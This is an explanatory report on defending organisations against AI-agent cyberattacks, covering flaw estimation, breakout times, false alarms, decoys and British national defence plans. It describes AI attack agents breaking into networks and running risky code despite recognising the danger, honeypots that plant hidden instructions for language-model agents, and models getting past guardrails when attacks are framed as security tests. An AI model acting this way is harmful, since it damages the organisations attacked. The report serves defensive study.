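Mozilla, quoted in The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, goes much further than Ozment and Schechter, claiming that Firefox's defects "are finite" and that it will become possible to find them all. Every program has a finite number of flaws, but the discoveries so far don't show that Firefox has few left. The rise from 22 flaws to 271 suggests that the first search missed most of what a better model could find. Some of the bugs had survived 15 or 20 years of human review. A fall in discoveries would be better evidence that few remain, especially if a stronger new model also found little.

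The overlap between two searches can also be used to estimate how many flaws remain. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If one search finds 100 flaws, a second finds 80, and 40 appear in both, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40, or 200. The two searches have found 140 between them, which leaves about 60 undiscovered. However, AI models tend to find the same flaws and miss the same ones, which increases the overlap and makes this estimate too low. Many flaws may therefore remain even when most new reports are duplicates.

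### When more searching helps the defender

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws. An attacker needs a flaw that the defender has not already found and repaired. When neither side searches much, the defender has rarely found the same flaw as the attacker, so more searching by both sides favours attack. Once both sides find nearly all the flaws, the defender has already repaired most of what the attacker finds, so more searching by both sides favours defence.

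A simplified version shows the effect. Suppose a program has M flaws, and each side has the same chance f of finding each one. For any one flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it is f(1 − f). The chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is:

1 − (1 − f(1 − f))^M

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker has a usable flaw, out of 10 | Attacker has a usable flaw, out of 1,000 |
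|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 94% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The danger is greatest when each side finds half of the flaws. A program with 1,000 flaws stays dangerous much longer than one with ten, because the defender has to find almost every flaw before the risk falls. Programming languages that prevent whole classes of flaw therefore also shorten the dangerous period.

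This version assumes that the defender repairs every flaw it finds in time. If it repairs a share r of them before an attack, f(1 − f) becomes f(1 − rf). Suppose both sides are certain to find ten flaws. If the defender has a 99% chance of repairing each one in time, the attacker has a 9.6% chance of having a usable flaw. If the defender's chance is 90%, the attacker's is 65%. If the defender repairs fewer than half of the flaws it finds in time, more searching by both sides always helps the attacker, right up to the point where both sides find every flaw. Many open-source projects could be repairing fewer than half in time until their maintainers catch up.

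The defender can also gain by searching first. If it finds and repairs 90% of the ten flaws while the attacker finds only 10%, the attacker's chance is again 9.6%. If the attacker has the better model and the figures are reversed, the attacker is almost certain to succeed. This is the best argument for giving defenders early access to strong models, as Project Glasswing does. But the advantage lasts only until attackers have equally good models, and defenders waste it if the flaws they found are still waiting for repair by then.

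The model leaves out new code, which adds flaws while both sides search, and treats all flaws as equally easy to find. In real software, an attacker may find a few very obscure flaws that every search by the defender missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is therefore a good reason to expect the balance to change with effort, but it can't be used to predict when. The jump in Firefox discoveries suggests that even well-maintained software was still far from the safe end of the table in early 2026.

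### Choosing what to repair first

A large organisation may have thousands of known flaws and enough staff to repair only a few dozen a week. It can rank them by whether an attacker can reach the flaw from outside, whether a working exploit exists, and how much damage a break-in would do. An imaginary company might rank four flaws like this:

| Flaw | Reachable from the internet | Known exploit | Likely consequence | When to repair it |
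|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login bypass on a print server with full network rights | Yes | Yes | Loss of the whole network | Now, or disconnect the server |
| Flaw in the software behind the public website | Yes | Not yet | Theft of customer data | Today |
| Flaw in the central directory | Only from office computers | Yes | Loss of the whole network | Today or tomorrow |
| Crash in an internal photo editor | No | No | Short interruption | With the next routine update |

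PHP's maintainers made a similar choice about a third flaw, leaving it for a routine release, which spared users a second emergency update within days. Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, reports that attackers can use the flaw only on servers with "a very unlikely combination" of settings. But an owner who uses those settings should treat it as urgent, because agents can check millions of servers for a rare configuration.

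The lack of a known exploit is also less reassuring than it once was. CISA keeps a public list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and many organisations patch those first. CISA added the PHP flaws to the list on 26 October, five days after the patches came out and nine days after Amazon saw the first attempt. A defender who waited for that listing would have been exposed to millions of attempts. For software that anyone on the internet can reach, it is safer to assume that an exploit will exist within hours of the patch.

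Flaws that an attacker can reach only from inside need attention too, because agents with a foothold can use them to gain more access. Several moderate flaws may also combine into a serious one, so scoring each flaw separately will miss some dangers.

When flaws are similarly urgent, the company should consider how long each takes to repair. Suppose one flaw has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million loss and takes 40 hours to repair. Repairing it prevents $2,500 of expected loss per hour of work. Another flaw has a 5% chance of causing the same loss but takes two hours to repair, so repairing it prevents $25,000 per hour and should come first. These probabilities are guesses, but even rough guesses can help the company avoid delaying a dozen quick repairs for one long, difficult one.

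Some flaws will have to stay unfixed because no patch exists or the machine can't be switched off. The company can put such a machine behind a gateway, as it would with old equipment, and give alerts from it priority over those from up-to-date machines.

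## Detecting and stopping an attack in the time available

An alert from an unpatched machine is useful only if someone stops the intruder before the damage is done. Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, made this into a rule. Protection holds only if the time it buys (P) is longer than the time needed to detect an attack (D) plus the time needed to respond (R):

P > D + R

Schwartau gives the example of a jewellery shop whose window offers no protection. If the alarm goes off after one second and the police take two minutes to arrive, robbers have 121 seconds to empty the shop. Glass that takes three minutes to break would stop them, but only because the alarm and the police are that quick. Without an alarm, robbers would eventually break through even very strong glass.

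If a protection fails before defenders can detect and stop an attack, the intruder has the time in between to do harm. Schwartau calls this exposure time and uses it to measure risk. He advises working on detection and response because nobody can reliably measure how long a protection will last. AI agents make that problem worse, since a protection lasts less time against faster attackers, even if the network hasn't changed.

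### Breakout times

After a break-in, the breakout time is a reasonable estimate of P, because an intruder who is still on one machine is much easier to remove. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminals took an average of 29 minutes to break out in 2025, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. The table compares both times with four imaginary defenders.

| Time to alert | Time to respond | Against the average of 29 minutes | Against the fastest, 27 seconds |
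|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 30 minutes | 2 minutes too late | Over 30 minutes too late |
| 1 second | 30 minutes | 1 minute too late | Over 29 minutes too late |
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 23 minutes to spare | Over 5 minutes too late |
| 1 second | 10 seconds | Over 28 minutes to spare | 16 seconds to spare |

The first defender would gain almost nothing from a faster alarm, because nearly all the delay comes after it. An older industry target, the "1-10-60" rule described in Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout*, does even worse. It allowed one minute to detect an intruder, ten to investigate and 60 to fix the problem, or 71 minutes in total. The average intruder in 2025 was free to move around after 29 minutes, 42 minutes before that limit.

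Stopping intruders faster than their average breakout time is not enough when there are many of them. If intruders are equally likely to break out at any moment, a team that needs six minutes to stop each one will be too late for about 19% of them. A company with one break-in a year could tolerate that risk, but 1,000 break-ins would lead to about 187 breakouts.

A defender can still stop an attack after a breakout, since the intruder may still be far from anything valuable. But the later stages can also be quick. In one intrusion CrowdStrike recorded, data theft began within four minutes, and the PaperCut agents' fastest domain takeover took five minutes.

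### The delay after the alarm

Marcus Hutchins argues in his MalwareTech article that when organisations fail to stop an attack in time, it is usually because they respond too slowly after detecting it. Security software on office computers is good at detecting when someone copies stored passwords, for example. But an analyst must then check the alert and declare an incident, and other departments must review it, before anyone removes the intruder. This can take days, partly because the team that watches the alerts often has no authority to disconnect anything.

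Companies now sell AI systems that check alerts in place of analysts. Hutchins points out that even if the AI checks an alert instantly, an average human attacker will win if removing them takes 30 minutes. He also thinks a defending AI has the harder job. An attacking agent can usually tell whether a step worked, whereas a defending one has to work out where the intruder is, what they have taken and whether a countermeasure would break something important.

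Faster checking is therefore not sufficient, but it can help a lot where alerts wait in a queue. Hutchins himself describes teams with so many alerts that attackers finish before anyone looks. If an alert waits two hours and the response takes 30 minutes, cutting the wait to one minute reduces the total from 150 minutes to 31. That is still too slow to stop the average intruder but fast enough to stop many slower ones. A company should therefore time each step before deciding which one to speed up.

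Hutchins recommends letting software act without waiting for people when an alert is of a type that is rarely wrong. The software would immediately cut the computer off from both the company network and the internet, and lock the accounts used on it. Most security software for office computers can already do this without AI. He reasons that staff can always reconnect a computer, but can't undo a ransomware attack that has locked the whole network.

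Locking the accounts matters as much as isolating the computer. Hutchins describes teams that wipe an infected machine without realising that the intruder has already used a stolen password to move to another.

### An early calculation for worms

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues modelled how quickly defenders would have to react to keep the Code Red worm from infecting more than 1% of vulnerable machines in a day. If defenders everywhere blocked the addresses of infected machines, they would have about 20 minutes to block each one. If they recognised and filtered out the worm's messages everywhere, they would have about two hours from the start of the outbreak.

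The 20-minute limit comes from the condition that each infected machine must infect fewer than one other before it is blocked. The Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, so each infected machine infected another about every 12 seconds. Blocking addresses would have contained Slammer only if each machine was blocked in less than 12 seconds, which is too little time for a person to make the decision.

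The AI worm in the 2026 experiment took days to spread, so a person could have kept up with it if anyone had been watching. People are therefore too slow to stop agents that repeat a finished exploit, but they may still be able to stop agents that have to work out each step. As models get faster and more skilled, more attacks will be too fast for people to stop.

### False alarms

Automatic responses depend on reliable alarms, which are hard to get because attacks are rare compared with normal activity. If a company records a million events a day, of which ten are hostile, a detector that catches all ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless events will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day. An analyst who opens an alert then has only about a 1% chance of finding an attack.

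| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

At ten minutes each, the 1,010 alarms would take 168 hours a day to check, which is the work of 21 analysts. If an AI reviewer checks the alarms first and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about ten false ones remain, and the analysts can examine all the alarms that are left properly. But if the reviewer also dismisses one real alarm in ten, it will miss one of the day's attacks. It may also make the same mistakes as the detector, in which case it will remove fewer false alarms than its test results suggest.

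Attackers could make the problem worse on purpose. If 1,000 agents each set off 20 extra alarms, the company's queue grows from 1,010 to 21,010. Analysts who pick alarms at random would have about a 5% chance of opening any given one that day. If they work through the queue in order, an alarm raised just after the extra ones waits almost 20 days. The agents setting off the extra alarms don't have to break into anything, so an operator could use cheap models for them and save the best one for the real intrusion.

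A defender who sees 20,000 extra alarms will know that something is wrong, so flooding can give the attacker away. Software can also group alarms that have the same cause, so 20,000 alarms about the same failed login attack might become a single item. Alarms from agents that vary their methods would be harder to group, and a patient attacker could raise the number of alarms slowly enough that staff mistake the increase for ordinary noise.

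### Actions authorised in advance

The best time to decide whether software may disconnect a server is before an attack, when the people who depend on that server can explain what would happen. The cost of a mistake varies enormously:

| Automatic action | Cost if the alarm was false | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut one office computer off the network | One person can't work for an hour or so | Reconnect it |
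| Lock one employee's account | The same, and the person may need help to get back in | Check the person's identity and unlock it |
| Hold a large outgoing transfer | A late delivery or backup | Release it |
| Change a password that a program uses | A service may stop | Find and update every copy of the password |
| Disconnect a server that customers use | Lost sales until it returns | Reconnect it and check for lost data |
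| Shut down hospital or factory equipment | Possible injuries | Not always possible |

A defender can calculate when to act on an alarm automatically instead of waiting for a person. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the loss that acting now instead of waiting would prevent if it is, and C the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Acting automatically is worthwhile when p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + L).

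If L is $100,000 and isolating an office computer by mistake costs $100, the alarm needs to be right only 0.1% of the time. If disconnecting a customer server by mistake costs $50,000, the alarm needs to be right at least a third of the time. The detector with 1,000 false alarms a day is therefore accurate enough to justify isolating office computers but not disconnecting the server.

A company that wrongly cut off 1,000 computers every day would soon switch the system off, even if the calculation showed it was worth running. It makes more sense to start with alarms that almost never go off by accident, such as those for copying stored passwords, and add others as their accuracy becomes clear. Money is also the wrong measure for the last row of the table. A hospital might let software cut a scanner's connection to the internet but have a person in the room decide whether to stop the scanner.

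Blocking internet addresses can also do harm. According to Xcelcor's *ArtexPot hacks back the ARTEX AI tool* (2026), on 5 December 2026 the FBI published 102 addresses linked to attacks by ARTEX and similar tools. The FBI advised companies to check the list against their own records before blocking anything, because cloud providers reassign addresses from one customer to another.

Attackers can also turn automatic responses against the defender. Agents with access to 1,000 computers could set off a serious alarm on each one, causing the company to disconnect its own staff. A limit on automatic isolation would prevent this, for example by requiring a person's approval after the first 50 computers in an hour. But the agents could then use up the limit with 50 unimportant machines and attack through the 51st. The company can reduce both dangers, though not remove them completely, by setting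 a separate limit for each department and letting a person on duty raise it within a minute or two.

### Slowing the agents down

A defender who can't respond any faster can try to increase P instead. Rate limits restrict how often someone can do something, such as log in or search a directory. A tarpit is a server that answers as slowly as it can while keeping the other side waiting.

Like caps on data transfer, both work much better when all the agents share one limit. If a tarpit holds each request for ten seconds, one agent needs almost 28 hours to make 10,000 requests, but a hundred agents working in parallel need only about 17 minutes. If the whole directory answers only one unusual request every ten seconds, however many agents are asking, 10,000 requests again take almost 28 hours. Ordinary users also have to wait, so a company can apply such a limit only to requests that those users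 rarely make, such as asking for a list of every account.

A delay also has to come after the point where the defender can notice the attack. If an attacker sets off an alarm and still needs an hour to reach the customer database, staff have an hour to respond. Slowing the attacker by an hour on the way to an unmonitored server doesn't help, because staff don't yet know about the attack. In Lohn's model, too, the outcome depends on how long it takes to get through a layer relative to how long detection takes.

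Defenders can also slow agents down by withholding information. Xcelcor relays FBI advice to stop websites from showing detailed error messages and software versions, because attack tools use them as clues. An agent that cannot see the version has to try several exploits instead of one. This takes the defender very little effort, but it won't stop an agent that can try them all.

### Decoys and fake credentials

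A decoy is something an attacker would want but nobody in the organisation has any reason to use. It may be a fake server, often called a honeypot, or a password left in a file, often called a canary. If someone tries the password, the defender can be almost certain there is an intruder. Decoys therefore cause few false alarms, though a backup program or a curious employee may occasionally set one off.

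Decoys are also one of the few defences that work better when there are more attackers. If 20 of the 1,000 accounts on a network are decoys, an agent that tries ten accounts at random has an 18% chance of hitting one, and an agent that tries 100 has an 87% chance. A group of agents that tries 500 accounts between them has a chance of over 99.99%.

Criminal use of ARTEX fits this pattern. Microsoft reports that attackers use it to explore networks, attack passwords and exploit web applications, and the first two touch many machines and accounts. This noisy activity can still be hard to spot. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes one agent that left 240 log entries during one step of an attack, and another that emailed more than 1,300 employees through an application's notification feature. An analyst has to find those 240 entries among everything else logged in the same hour, whereas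 a decoy produces a single alert that shows which account the intruder is using.

Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, described the most detailed test in *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, published in November 2026. Tracebit gave agents limited access to a copy of a company's Amazon cloud account. The agents ran on AntiFox, a modified version of ARTEX. Without decoys, they reached an objective, such as protected data or greater privileges, in 58 of 60 runs. Tracebit then added nine traps. One was a fake security report that described systems with real weaknesses as honeypots, to discourage the agents from attacking them.

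With the traps in place, the agents reached an objective in only 11 of 59 runs, and they touched a decoy in every run.

| Model | Median time to first decoy | Runs that reached an objective | Median time to first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 1 min 31 s | 1 of 10 | 12 min 22 s |
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 min 36 s | 0 of 10 | None reached |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 min 43 s | 5 of 9 | 48 min 18 s |
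| Kimi K3 | 3 min 54 s | 1 of 10 | 34 min 4 s |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4 min 6 s | 2 of 10 | 39 min 13 s |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 min 46 s | 2 of 10 | 19 min 10 s |

For the five models that succeeded at least once, the typical gap between the first alarm and the first objective was roughly 11 to 46 minutes. The gap is approximate because the alarm times come from all runs and the objective times only from successful ones. By Schwartau's rule, defenders have to respond within that gap. The water utility's staff in CISA's test took just under 11 minutes on average, which would have been barely fast enough against the fastest model. An automatic lock on the account that touched the decoy would easily have been fast enough.

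Unless defenders responded, the traps would only have delayed an operator with many agents. At a success rate of 11 in 59, five independent runs have a 64% chance of at least one success, and ten runs have an 87% chance. Tracebit tested all nine traps together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from misleading text and how much from agents wasting time on fake targets. Tracebit ran the test in a network it had built, against agents whose operator had made no effort to avoid decoys.

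A decoy can raise an alarm and also help a defender identify what kind of attacker has arrived. Reworr and Volkov (2024) showed this in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, before attacks by AI agents were common. They put fake servers on the internet for about three months and recorded 8,130,731 attempts to break in. To find AI agents, they hid instructions in the servers' replies that only a language model would follow, and measured how quickly the attacker answered. They found eight possible agents, or about one in a million attempts, though that share is now badly out of date.

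### Decoys that strike back

On 28 November 2026, the security firm NebuSec released *ArtexPot*, a set of seven fake targets that run NebuSec's code inside the attacker's system. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) describes three ways they do this.

The first exploits a flaw in an attacker's tool. One decoy website appears to have left its source code exposed, and the agent downloads the code with a popular program that NebuSec had found a way to attack. The second hides commands in files that run code when someone opens them, such as certain kinds of Python backup. In the third, the decoy offers working passwords that the agent can get only by running a supplied program. NebuSec says the agent recognised the danger in these cases and ran the program anyway, because the passwords were real.

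NebuSec tested the first six decoys on ARTEX 0.3.15 with two models, DeepSeek and GPT-5.6, three times each. The decoys worked in 33 of 36 runs, mostly in under three minutes. A run counted as a success only if NebuSec could then complete four more tasks inside the attacker's system. The seventh decoy, designed using lessons from those runs, worked in all eight of its tests.

Hidden instructions to the model failed in all eight attempts. Tracebit's fake report seems to have worked better, which suggests that agents may be better at ignoring a target's commands than at doubting false information about the target. The comparison is weak because the two companies tested different things and because eight failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 30%.

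The successes depended heavily on how ARTEX was built. Version 0.3.15 ran everything with full administrator rights in one container, a closed-off part of a computer. The container also held the operator's key for the AI model and the database passwords, so code that got in could reach both. Nobody has shown a way to get from the container to the rest of the attacker's computer. David advises legitimate users of AI agents to give each task a separate, disposable container with no secrets in it. Criminals can do the same, and the decoys would then capture very little.

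Striking back is also legally dangerous. Xcelcor cites the Cloud Security Alliance's warning that the main American law on computer crime makes no exception for victims. The attacking container may be on a computer that belongs to an innocent customer of a hosting company, an earlier victim, or even a security firm that someone else has hired to run a legal test. A defender who runs code there could damage the wrong person's system and commit a crime. NebuSec allows only research and authorised use of ArtexPot, and designed its own public decoy to collect basic information and then disconnect.

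Ordinary decoys avoid most of these problems because they only record what happens on the defender's own systems. NebuSec also reported catching some live attackers, but outsiders have questioned how many of those were NebuSec's own tests. For now, ArtexPot is better evidence of how carelessly attackers run their agents than of how defenders should respond.

### Whether better agents would recognise decoys

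The evidence does not support the claim that every AI attacker will remain easy to trick. *When the Honeypot Fights Back* relays an argument for this claim from Talos, a security research group, which says that AI agents can't know when someone is deceiving them because they only produce plausible responses to whatever they are shown. But NebuSec's agents noticed that a program was risky before they ran it, and Xcelcor mentions a report that one version of ARTEX already has a feature for spotting honeypots.

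Tracebit's results don't settle the question either. GPT-6 Astra took about eight times as long to touch a decoy as GPT-5.6 Cyber did, which could mean that it was more careful or just that it worked more slowly. It still touched a decoy in all ten runs and never reached an objective, so any extra caution did not help it.

Better agents will probably learn to recognise poor decoys. A fake administrator account that nobody has ever logged in to looks suspicious, as does a server full of passwords with no other files. Defenders can use real types of account and give decoys a believable history, perhaps with AI's help. They can also change the decoys often, so that any list of them that agents share is soon out of date.

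If a fake password looks exactly like a real one, even a superhuman agent can only identify it by trying it, which sets off an alarm. If one in five passwords on a network is fake and an agent needs to use three, it has a 51% chance of avoiding the fakes. The agents' operator could use one agent to test each password and keep the rest hidden, but this fails if the defender changes all the exposed passwords after the first alarm.

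Decoys increase P even if no agent ever touches one, because suspicion also hinders the attacker. An agent that checks every account's history before using it gives the defender more time, and one that avoids anything doubtful will miss some real opportunities.

Decoys are much less useful against an agent that doesn't need to search. In some of the PaperCut break-ins, the agents landed directly on the machine that controlled the domain, so there was no route on which to plant a fake password. An attacker with a zero-day in the customer database can also go straight to the data. Against these attacks, the defender has to rely on fast automatic containment and on having removed the shortest routes beforehand.

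## Protecting many organisations at once

A company that removes every intruder within minutes can still suffer when attackers disrupt its suppliers or the public services it relies on. In November 2026, a cyberattack led Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to switch off online services for pensions and benefits. *Who Pays for Cyberwar?* (Blakeley, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the attack "enabled by AI".

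A human expert attacks only a few organisations, so most never face one. Agents can attack every organisation that runs the same product, so a single flaw can lead to hundreds of break-ins, as one in PaperCut did. Ellis describes an operator who attacks tens of thousands of targets while out at lunch, though this is an illustration and not a measurement.

### How many fall together

Suppose 1,000 organisations each have a 99% chance of getting through a given week without a break-in. On average, ten will be broken into each week. If their risks are independent, the chance that none will be is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, which is roughly one week in 440 years. For an even chance of a week with no break-ins, each organisation would need a 99.93% chance of avoiding one that week.

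Shared software leaves the average at ten but changes the spread. In the last two rows of the table, attackers have a 1% chance each week, for each product, of finding a flaw that lets them into every copy.

| What the 1,000 organisations run | Chance that none falls in a week | Chance of a mass break-in within a year | Organisations hit each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated systems | 0.004% | Practically none | – |
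| Five products, with 200 users each | 95% | 93% | Usually 200 |
| One product | 99% | 41% | 1,000 |

The number of organisations broken into at once matters because a country has a limited number of specialists to restore them. If they can restore 50 organisations a week, they can deal with ten quickly, but the last of 200 waits four weeks and the last of 1,000 waits 20. If organisations are spread across five products rather than all using one, mass break-ins become more frequent, but most organisations keep running during each one. The benefit shrinks if the products share a component, as many website programs share PHP.

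A shared flaw can also interrupt services that nobody has broken into. Blakeley writes that 32 central government services in Britain, some local councils and the BBC went offline as a precaution after critical flaws were found.

Organisations also endanger one another directly. Greig reports that ARTEX agents have mapped which organisations trust each other and compromised suppliers with weak security. A supplier has little reason to count its customers' losses when deciding how much to spend on security, so it will tend to spend too little.

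### The security poverty line

Some organisations could not afford adequate security even if they wanted it. Wendy Nather, a researcher at the password company 1Password, calls the threshold for affording it the "security poverty line". SiliconANGLE's *Expanding cyberattack surface from AI agents, models and rogue nations raises new alarms* (2026) quotes her example of a shop with a 1% profit margin. If the shop sells $1 million of goods a year, it makes $10,000 in profit. A $5,000 security service takes half of that, and the shop would have to sell another $500,000 of goods to earn it back.

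Kovar (2026), in *Sophos Exec*, describes a talk by Scott Barlow of the security company Sophos, who defines the line by expertise, the ability to carry out a plan, and influence, as well as money. By that definition, even a large organisation can fall below it. Influence matters because a small customer can rarely persuade a software maker to change its product. Barlow was speaking to firms that sell security services, so he had a commercial reason to stress the gap, but the calculation for the shop doesn't depend on his claims.

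Poor security does the most harm where people's lives depend on a service. *Fragile Foundations* (Ellis, 2026) describes a 100-day project, due to end on 10 December 2026, to help "cyber-poor" operators of water, power and emergency care, who can tolerate only hours of downtime. Ellis thinks most remedies will come from engineering rather than computer security. For example, a pump that staff can run by hand keeps working whatever happens to the network.

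Lenders may widen the security gap between large companies and poor ones. TechTarget's *AI will drive up credit cost of weak cyberdefenses, says Moody's* (2026) reports a warning from the credit-rating company that weak security will raise borrowing costs. Higher costs give a large company a reason to improve, but a poor one would pay more for the loan it needs to replace old equipment.

### Moving the work to software makers and central services

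If 1,000 customers each need ten hours to find and correct an unsafe default setting, they spend a total of 10,000 hours, and those without a specialist may never do it. The software's maker might need 500 hours to change the setting for everyone. For example, PaperCut runs with the highest privileges on its server by default, and its maker could reconsider that once for all its customers.

Makers have a weak incentive to do this work when their customers bear the losses. Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* reports that the British government plans to consult on whether liability for cyber incidents "should sit differently across the economy". Liability would give makers a stronger reason to ship safe products, but they would pass on some of the cost in higher prices. Liability would also be unworkable for volunteers who give their code away, unless the law placed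 the duty on the companies that sell products containing that code.

A central service, such as email or hosting that specialists run for many small organisations, lets them share the cost of expertise, but a compromise of the service can expose them all. Suppose a service with 1,000 customers cuts each one's weekly risk of a break-in from 1% to 0.2%, but has a 0.05% chance each week of a compromise that exposes every customer. The average number of break-ins, including those from a shared compromise, falls from ten a week to 2.5, but there is a 2.6% chance each year that all 1,000 customers are broken into at once.

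For organisations below the poverty line, that is usually a good trade-off, provided that the central service has far stronger protection than its customers could buy. The ConnectWise intrusion shows the danger. One compromised supplier led to attempted sign-ins to thousands of customer accounts, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

In June 2026 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, proposed working with the cloud, telecoms and technology companies in this shared layer to secure it. Martin reports that the National Cyber Action Plan, which the government launched on 9 December, gives the companies no new duties beyond those in a bill already in progress. The bill will regulate data centres and some companies that run other organisations' computer systems.

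### Britain's Cyber Shield

The most ambitious national proposal is Cyber Shield, which the NCSC is developing with the government's technology department. "Red" agents would look for weaknesses in important networks, and "blue" agents would repair them and contain intruders. Each organisation would control its own agents, which would also share what they learn. At the national level, the system would scan British networks and respond to threats, for example by blocking a malicious web address everywhere at once.

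This design gives defenders some of the attackers' advantages. If one blue agent works out how to stop an attack, the others can copy the defence before the same attack reaches them. But a mistake would spread in the same way. Wrongly blocking an address for one hospital causes a local nuisance, but blocking it nationally could cut off every hospital from a service they all use. Operators could try each action on a few organisations first, but they would lose some of the speed that justifies the project.

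Much of the system does not exist yet. The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation* reports that national scanning already happens in some form, but nobody has built fully autonomous repair. The NCSC's July 2026 proposal contained no timeline. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* reports that two months earlier, the director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, had spoken of a capability that would be operational within five years.

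HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces £60 million for Cyber Shield, including £25 million for a fund to support British companies. Another £70 million will pay for a centre that uses AI to find vulnerabilities across the economy. Stan (2026) points out in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package* that the Treasury did not specify how far the tools would act without human oversight. Cyber Shield can respond in seconds only if its tools can act without waiting for an official.

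Security companies doubt that the organisations Cyber Shield is meant to protect are ready for it. In Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, Michael Adjej of Illumio argues that old equipment and slow patching will keep defence well below machine speed. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asks who would act on the findings of a national scanner. This matters because volunteers and small organisations already have more known flaws than they can repair.

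### Early access for defenders

AI companies can give defenders a strong model before releasing it to everyone, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed an open letter calling for a surge in AI-powered defence. They warned that defenders have little time before attacks become more sophisticated (Otto, 2026, *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*). Some of the signatories sell the models that defenders would use.

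Some evidence suggests that governments can benefit. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two pilots with leading models helped to find and fix over 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. The figure isn't broken down by severity, so it can't show how many serious break-ins the pilots prevented.

Early access to a model does little for a clinic that has no engineers to run it. The clinic gains much more when the makers of its software get access, because their fixes can reach it through automatic updates. Makers of widely used products therefore have a better claim to early access than most of the organisations that use them.

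The number of partners also needs a limit, since attackers steal keys to AI models. If each partner has a 0.1% chance a month of losing its key, the chance that at least one partner loses its key within six months is 26% with 50 partners and 70% with 200. A company that notices the theft can cancel the key, but the thief might have found several flaws by then.

### Shared warnings

The first organisation attacked can protect others by warning them. In the PaperCut campaign, a warning sent an hour after the main attack began would have been too late for about a fifth of the eventual victims, and one sent at the end of that day would have been too late for about half. The rest could have disconnected their print servers if they had seen the warning and had someone on duty to act on it.

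The NCSC runs a free Early Warning service that alerts organisations to vulnerabilities. In July 2026 the government launched a pledge that asks companies to join the service, make their boards responsible for security, and require their suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a certificate of basic protections. Ministers wrote personally to every company in the FTSE 350, an index of large British firms, but Martin reports that fewer than 15 signed up at the launch. This is evidence of weak interest in the pledge, but it doesn't show how many companies use the service, since they can do so without signing.

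Governments also need victims to report attacks, but companies may not do so for fear of lawsuits. *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing* (Stan, 2026) describes an American plan to encourage voluntary reports by easing companies' liability. A law that supports such sharing may expire, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). Britain intends to make medium and large businesses report ransomware attacks. Compulsory reporting would tell governments about more attacks, but it would help other potential victims only if someone turned the reports into warnings within minutes or hours.

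### Banning accounts and withdrawing tools

AI companies can also ban accounts they catch being used for attacks. A ban makes the attacker open a new account, steal an API key or switch to another model. How much this helps depends on what the attacker can switch to.

Suppose a company's model costs an attacker $10 per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time, so each success costs $50 on average. If the ban makes the attacker switch to an open-weight model that costs the same per attempt but succeeds only 10% of the time, each success costs $100. An attack must earn more than it costs, so the ban doubles the value of the smallest worthwhile target. But if the open-weight model costs only $2 per attempt, each success costs $20, and the attacker would have preferred that model even without the ban.

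Criminals who use ARTEX seem to be in the second position, since they mostly choose DeepSeek's models over Claude or GPT. Greig quotes the FBI's explanation that these models balance ability with low cost and show a "lack of observable guardrails" when someone describes an attack as a security test. Bans are more useful against attackers who need the best models, for example to find zero-days. They also work when an attacker rents an open-weight model from a hosting company, which can close the account, but not when the attacker runs the model on their own chips.

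Withdrawing the attack tool ARTEX had even less visible effect. Its developer published it on the code-sharing site GitHub on 26 July 2026. On 8 October, after attackers had used the tool for crimes, the developer announced that updates would stop and the code would no longer be public. On 13 November the FBI warned that modified versions, archived copies and a paid edition were still circulating.

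YAC News reports that one group now maintains its own open version of the copied tool, and another has translated it into English. The security company ReversingLabs sorted 184 samples into 11 families built on the same core, some with new names or disguised control pages. The withdrawal clearly did not remove the tool. It may have slowed some newcomers, but nobody has published a count of attacks before and after it.

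Attackers who rely on copies of the same software also share its weaknesses. Someone hid a backdoor in a ready-made ARTEX package that was downloaded about 9,000 times. In early November, researchers found 62 installations of the package on the internet. There is no public report of anyone using the backdoor, and some of the people who downloaded the package may have been legitimate testers.

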